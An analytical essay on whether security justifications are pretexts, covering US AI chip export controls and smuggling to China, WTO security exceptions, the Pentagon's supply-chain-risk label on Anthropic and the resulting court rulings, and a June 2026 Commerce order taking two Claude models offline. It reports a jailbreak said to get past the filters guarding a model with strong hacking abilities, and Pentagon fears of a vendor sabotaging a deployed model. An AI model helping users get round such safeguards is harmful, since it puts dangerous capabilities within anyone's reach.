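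The stated rationale for the controls became harder to believe in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, in effect banning a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration reversed the decision during trade talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the talks, called the ban "a negotiating chip". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

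In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips". In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that Trump had asked for half the proceeds of the H200 sales, Huang had offered 15 per cent, and they had settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

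Critics got another example when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year, until 9 November 2026, a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths.

Revenue is an unlikely motive. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them. The federal government's 25 percent share of those sales would be $600 million, less than it spends in an hour. The president's wish for a visible deal and for leverage over Beijing is a more likely motive.

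### Can a security aim survive bargaining?

Defenders reply that governments often bargain over things they sincerely fear, as the superpowers did with nuclear missiles. The H20 deal may also have exchanged one security interest for another, since the rare-earth magnets Washington got in return go into fighter jets and missiles. Defenders of the 2022 rules can add that a different president adopted them. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan (2023) denied that the controls were the "technology blockade" Beijing described and said they covered a narrow slice of technology.

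The administration also had a security argument for the sales. If Chinese developers depend on American chips, the argument runs, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and the United States keeps its influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened the way for the H200, attached these conditions:

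- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the sale must not breach the controls on military users.
- Shipments to China stay at or below half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States.
- The exports do not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

The last two conditions protect an American lead in computing power, and only the screening conditions deal directly with the Chinese army. The testing condition also gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charged an import tariff when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan for testing.

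The defence works well for the 2022 rules but badly for the 2025 ban. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, officials needed to explain why a far stronger chip was safe to sell by December, when the concern about China's army still applied. The sequence suggests that security was one of the administration's motives but a rather weak one, since it was willing to give up much of the protection for other goals. The administration continued to withhold Blackwell, Nvidia's stronger generation of chips.

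Distrust that one administration earns may undermine another's rules, much as disapproval of one punishment spilled over to an unrelated park curfew in Alam and Rai's experiments. Foreign officials deal with the same agency, BIS, and hear the same reason for the rules whichever president is in office.

Congress moved to take away some of the president's bargaining power. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The act would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, wants tight controls. But the bill would also make the safety rationale more credible, because the president could not offer China chips in trade talks if the law banned their sale.

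### The rules in force in late 2026

Until BIS added a rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. For four years, the controls had a gap that was hard to reconcile with fear of Chinese military AI. Sceptics could conclude that officials were not serious. A more mundane explanation is that BIS left an old legal opinion in place while the technology changed.

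Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new provisions, which combine with the January rule as follows:

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker chips, shipped from the United States to a buyer in China | BIS decides case by case, under the January conditions |
| Stronger chips to China | BIS presumes refusal |
| Controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | BIS presumes refusal |
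| Controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports |
| Chips for a data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence needed |

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200 chips, enough for a small data centre. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

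The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The Treasury also runs trade negotiations with China, so its involvement is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks the controls are meant for bargaining.

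### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Working largely from press reports, they estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is little more than an informed guess.

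In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. It also reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $490,000 in China, about 50% more than in the United States. At that price, the $1 billion minimum would buy about 16,000 chips, or 65,000 a year if the trade continued at the same rate, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range.

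The controls made buyers pay a 50 per cent premium, but determined ones with money could still get the chips.

Prosecutors have since brought larger cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that about $510 million of servers had gone to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Larger cases don't by themselves show that smuggling grew.

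In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He did not say how many chips were involved. McGuire thought the most important purpose of the hearings was to establish how many chips had reached China, and that Huang "could not, or would not" help.

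Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing chips to China. McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, writes that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers, and that Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars of chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

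### Disbelief or profit?

Profit explains most of the smuggling. At the prices the Financial Times reported, a seller could make up to about $160,000 above the American price on each B200 server smuggled into China, before costs. By the inequality given earlier, a seller's sense of duty to obey would have to outweigh that gain to prevent the sale without enforcement. Few people feel that strongly about an export regulation, even one they believe in. Chinese buyers have no duty to obey American law, and their own government calls the controls illegitimate.

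Disbelief matters more among the people who could stop the trade, such as customs officers in third countries and compliance managers at chip companies, because they decide how hard to look. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, saying they had spurred Chinese competitors. In his Senate statement, he said that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully. A company can sincerely hold both views and still be slow to ask where a large customer's chips end up. But a company that supported the policy would have had the same commercial reason to be slow, so we can't tell from the Megaspeed case whether disbelief or commercial interest mattered.

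The senators also distrusted the sellers and their own government. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the core issue was trust in American companies. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, alleged that Huang's friends in the administration stood to make money from "selling out". Warren was looking for a hidden motive behind the exemptions, whereas critics in the 1990s had looked for one behind the restriction on encryption.

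One could test whether disbelief or the price gap drove smuggling by tracking grey-market prices and volumes over time. If disbelief drove it, smuggling should have risen after July 2025, when the H20 reversal made the safety rationale look weakest, even where the price gap stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published this data.

### The countries that make the machines

The US controls on chipmaking equipment needed help from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, and Japanese firms make many of the other tools. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan restricted 23 kinds of equipment from July of that year, and the Netherlands restricted some of ASML's machines from September. Neither government named China in its rules, and both cited security.

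ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, was more sceptical, saying in September 2024 that the American push for restrictions was becoming more "economically motivated". His predecessor had complained that ideology was driving the debate. ASML complied anyway, as the encryption vendors had. Within days of Fouquet's remark, the Dutch government extended its controls to more machines.

Dutch industry, at least, seems to have gone along with the controls without much belief in their stated rationale. The American foreign direct product rules gave the Dutch a further reason to cooperate, since Washington could try to control foreign machines containing American parts whether or not their makers' governments agreed. By issuing its own licences, the Dutch government at least kept control of the decisions. Washington still wanted tighter restrictions. McGuire reports that a bill called the MATCH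 Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, and he expected Congress to pass it.

### The three-tier rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most of the remaining countries got a national allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, with various exceptions and ways to earn more.

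The official case openly combined security with commerce. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and in the same passage called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". A country in the middle group could reasonably wonder whether its chip allowance served security or commerce.

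The ranking divided the European Union, putting ten members in the first group and 17, including Poland, in the second. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They objected to the suggestion that the EU was part of the smuggling problem, but did not dispute that smuggling was a danger. Nvidia went further and accused the government of using a pretext, calling the rule "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure".

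In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a risk-research company. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and American partners. We can't tell how much the foreign complaints influenced the decision, because the new president was already inclined to drop his predecessor's rule and Nvidia was lobbying hard against it.

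The November 2026 rule formally repealed the three tiers but brought back a small version of them. BIS says the five newly listed countries face licence requirements because they pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, a more specific reason than the 2025 rule offered to Poland. The exemption for companies with American headquarters lets an American cloud provider in Malaysia get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. This may be sensible, as American firms are easier to punish, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. Stan reports that Commerce may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. The day after the announcement, EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported only that Singapore was reviewing the rule.

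### How Beijing read the controls

Chinese officials have treated the controls as containment from the start. The foreign ministry accused Washington in October 2022 of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. Lamb (2022), in an opinion article for the state broadcaster CGTN, attributed the wider strategy behind Sullivan's speech to a "Cold War mentality". These are interested parties who would have said much the same about a sincere rule.

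The Chinese public's view is harder to establish. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones. This preference is consistent with suspicion of foreign rule-makers, but the experiment did not mention chips.

Beijing's treatment of the chips it could buy is more revealing than its statements. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for sale, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to be able to report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, would have required this to catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief argued against adding them, citing the failure of the Clipper chip.

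No one published evidence of a back door in the H20. A location check also differs from a back door because it can show that a chip has moved without revealing what it computes. But Nvidia's denial could not settle whether the H20 had a back door, just as the NSA's denial could not settle the question for its Simon and Speck ciphers. Nvidia has since deployed Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggling, but this is unlikely to reassure a suspicious regulator.

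Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that some officials had taken offence at Lutnick, who had said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He was defending the sales to an American audience, but his remark gave the Chinese government a reason to refuse them.

The same thing happened with the H200. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000.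 The Chinese government, rather than the American one, was now holding the chips back through its own import licences.

Fear of back doors is only one possible reason for China's limits on chip imports. The limits also provide customers for Chinese chipmakers, which China wants. Outsiders can suspect Beijing of using security as a cover for industrial policy on much the same grounds that Beijing suspects Washington.

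In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public is exempt. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The two governments now justify their controls in similar language, and neither has shown any sign of believing the other's justification.

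### How trade law tests a security claim

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans, but Article XXI of its main treaty on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that the member alone makes this judgement. A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory.

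The panel found that whether there is a war or "other emergency in international relations" is a matter of fact that judges can decide for themselves. Ordinary political or economic disagreements are not enough. The member decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The less the situation resembles war, the more the member has to explain. The measure must also have a plausible connection with the emergency. Russia met these requirements easily because its relations with Ukraine had collapsed after 2014 and the two countries were in armed conflict.

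The panel warned members against "re-labelling" trade interests as security interests, but it did not search for Russia's real motive. A government with mixed motives can pass this test of pretext as long as its security reason is plausible.

China brought a complaint about the chip rules in December 2022. The United States answered that WTO panels should not judge national security, and the case did not get beyond consultations. Under the reasoning in the Russia case, Washington might struggle to show an emergency, since it is not in armed conflict with China. In late 2022 other panels found that no emergency justified US steel tariffs or US labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States would have a better argument under another part of Article XXI, which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The H20 reversal and the revenue shares could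 weaken that argument, because a panel might ask how a measure serves essential security if the government will lift it in return for magnets or a share of revenue.

A ruling would have had little practical force. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did with the steel rulings.

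## The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label and the courts' tests for pretext

In February and March 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from military work as a national security risk and told every other federal agency to stop using its Claude models. Anthropic sued in two courts, saying the government was punishing it for speaking out. A federal judge in San Francisco agreed in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the military's exclusion of Claude. American judges can ask whether a stated security reason was the real one, whereas the WTO panel in the Russian transit case asked only whether the reason was plausible.

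### Two limits on Claude

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and fires without a human decision.

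For two years nobody at the Pentagon recorded a security concern about these limits. Officials granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn they asked it to drop the limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

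On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The government then took three actions:

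- On 27 February President Trump, in a social media post, ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
- About an hour later Hegseth posted an order to apply the label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, under two different laws.

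### How American judges test a stated reason

The leading case on invented reasons is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for an agency to request it, and that he had finally approached the attorney general himself.

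The justices accepted that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence could have supported doing so. But five justices found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration dropped the question soon afterwards. The majority also held that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because officials had other, unstated reasons too. Challengers must therefore show that the stated reason was a pretext, which is usually hard to prove.

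In a First Amendment retaliation claim, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to show that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

The last step keeps the government from losing over a motive that made no difference to its decision. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher who had leaked a memo to a radio station and made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court held that the board could win by proving it would have dropped the teacher for the gestures alone.

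This resembles the earlier thought experiment for spotting a pretext, except that judges imagine the case without the speech instead of without the danger. They can't observe that case either, but the burden of proof has shifted to the government, so it loses if the evidence leaves the answer unclear.

### Judge Lin's order of 27 August

Lin first considered the timing. The government's case for the label rested entirely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, dated Monday 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Government lawyers replied that an official may favour an outcome before the paperwork is done, citing a case in which the Supreme Court had allowed this. Lin answered that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael wrote the justification in one business day and Hegseth signed the designation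 on the next. The only earlier document was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's threat, in which Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks.

In their posts, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both accused it of trying to strong-arm the military, which Lin read as a complaint about public pressure. That reading is debatable, since Trump went on to complain that the company wanted to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service. The memorandum that the Pentagon wrote to defend the label is better evidence that Anthropic's speech to the press was an official reason for it. In it, Michael gave four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its request for an "approval role" in operations, its "increasingly hostile manner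 through the press", and its questioning of how the military had used Claude in one operation.

The other reasons looked weaker. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called. One unnamed executive had asked the question about the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

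The central fear in the memorandum was that Anthropic would switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a battle. Anthropic swore that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael had called interference "reasonably likely" in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only remaining issue specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's loss of trust in it.

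The Pentagon's other conduct did not fit the fear of sabotage either. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had talked about declaring it essential. It would be strange to compel a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software, even if a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. On 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was a "hostile party", Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities.

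Finally, the ban was far wider than the risk. Hidden flaws in military software would not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* quotes an example from Lin's preliminary ruling in March: under the ban, a firm "that used Claude to power its customer service chatbot" could not be a defence contractor. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and they did not defend that part of the ban.

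### The government's answers

The government mainly replied that this was a contract dispute and not about speech. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms silently. Lin rejected this for three reasons. The government had written elsewhere that it would fear tampering whatever contractual rights it had, so accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the label. The limits had been in force for two years without trouble. And nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported on the negotiations.

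The first is the least convincing, because a supplier's refusal can reveal an attitude that would still worry a customer after the supplier gave in. The other two are stronger, though neither rules out that the Pentagon changed its mind about the limits for its own reasons.

Government lawyers also argued that the Pentagon would not have gone on negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the Pentagon was doing both, making a public example of Anthropic while quietly trying to reach a deal. The label may also have been leverage. An official who wanted better terms could threaten the label, impose it when the company refused, and keep bargaining, without caring much what Amodei had told reporters. Hegseth made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract. In that case the sabotage story would still be a pretext, but for hard bargaining rather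 than censorship. The insults and the memorandum's complaint about the press point to punishment, and both motives may have been at work.

The government's lawyers also asked for great deference to its prediction about national security. Lin replied that deference could not make up for the lack of an articulable reason to expect sabotage, especially since the government could simply have stopped buying Claude. She found that the label violated both the statute and the Constitution. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department had used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress what milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government called these errors harmless.

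Lin ruled for Anthropic only in part, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision of 25 September

Challenges under the second law behind the label, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude from its supply chain.

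Katsas's argument did not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. He reasoned that Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left commanders unsure that Claude would work when they needed it.

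The majority then applied a law about sabotage to this ordinary worry. Congress had defined supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the list was about people with hostile intent. The majority read "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, roughly to operate or control skilfully. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, the majority held that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

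On the speech claim, Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had given prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) had said in its brief that it received the formal determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March, though a letter announcing the label had reached it on 4 March.

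Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes the dissent. Henderson objected that the majority's reading turns any contractor into a security risk if it is willing to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A company that publishes its limits and asks the customer to sign them is not deceiving anybody. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

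(The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case, has Henderson arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. The quotations from the dissent show the opposite, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contrasts the majority's reliance on a dictionary with what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

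### Why the results differ

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on military procurement (first passed in 2010) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the danger | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Catch-all verb | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| What the judges reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the formal label | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
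| Speech claim | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |

Under the older law, the Pentagon had to portray an American supplier as a potential saboteur, and the evidence for that was very poor. Under the 2018 law, as the majority read it, officials needed to show only that Anthropic's limits might stop Claude from working as the Pentagon wanted, which Anthropic admitted. When a statute requires officials to prove less, they can more easily give a true reason, which makes pretext harder to show.

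It also mattered which government actions were under review. The best evidence against the government was the breadth of the ban, and most of that breadth came from the two social media posts. The exclusion at issue in Washington was narrower and fit the stated concern much better.

Neither difference fully explains the split on free speech, because the Constitution is the same in both courts. On that issue, the judges disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin treated Anthropic's public campaign about its limits as the speech at issue, and found complaints about it in the Pentagon's memorandum. The majority considered whether Hegseth acted because of the company's refusal to sign or its support for regulation, and decided it was the refusal. The judges also weighed the same incidents differently. Lin described a refusal of requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem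 with the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. Katsas counted refusals of government requests as support for the exclusion.

Deference probably did some of the rest. According to the Clearinghouse, when the same appeals panel refused to suspend the label in April, it set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. (Suspicion can extend to judges as well. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush, another Republican, appointed Henderson.)

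The government most plausibly had mixed motives for the exclusion and a pretext for the measures that went beyond it. A military has an ordinary reason not to want a supplier that can forbid lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. Thayer had filed a brief for the government, but the argument is a sound reason to change suppliers. It does not justify a government-wide ban or a boycott by every defence contractor.

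### Obedience without belief

Federal agencies obeyed within hours or days, and few showed signs of considering the danger. One State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS" (the president). The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Private firms began complying with an order that had no legal basis. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to weapons. In the earlier inequality, the gain from keeping Claude was small because rival models were available, while the possible penalty was the loss of all military business. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's order informally, by denying contracts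 to companies that ignored it. Contractors therefore had strong reason to comply whether or not they believed the rationale.

Those who disbelieved the Pentagon's rationale filed briefs on Anthropic's side in Washington, including groups of retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. Thayer's brief was the only outside one for the government. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

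### What judges can see

Much of the evidence of motive was public from the start. Anyone could read the two posts and see how far the ban went, and Amodei's 26 February statement had disclosed the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

The lawsuit added the government's own file to the evidence. In this kind of case, an agency has to certify the documents behind its decision, so Lin could see when Michael wrote the memorandum and, just as important, that almost nothing came before it. Outsiders can rarely establish that a file is empty. During the encryption disputes of the 1990s, a committee needed security clearances to check the government's secret evidence, whereas here the government put its entire record on the public docket.

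Litigation also made the government explain itself on the record. Michael had to describe the danger in sworn declarations, and his description changed within a week, once Anthropic's engineers could respond to it. The government's counsel would not answer yes or no when asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

Judges also have limited evidence of officials' motives. They did not hear what Trump and Hegseth said to each other, and they normally review an agency's decision using only the file that the agency supplies. Lin could consider Michael's friendly email as evidence of pretext only because the file already suggested bad faith. Officials can also withhold the file. The older statute bars federal courts from reviewing a supply chain decision when the Pentagon limits its disclosure, although an article in Lawfare argued that Anthropic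 had several ways around that clause. The Pentagon did not use the clause in this case. In June 2026, when the government used export law to force two newer Anthropic models offline, it did not publish the order.

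## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, including Americans. Officials said users could bypass the safeguards on a model with dangerous hacking capabilities. Because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over the supply chain label, many people suspected the administration was punishing the company.

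### From release to recall and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, mainly filters (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking). These safeguards kept ordinary customers from using Mythos's abilities, so a serious jailbreak of Fable could have made those abilities available to anyone.

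| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order for voluntary government testing of frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models |
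| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The partial return covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

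### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

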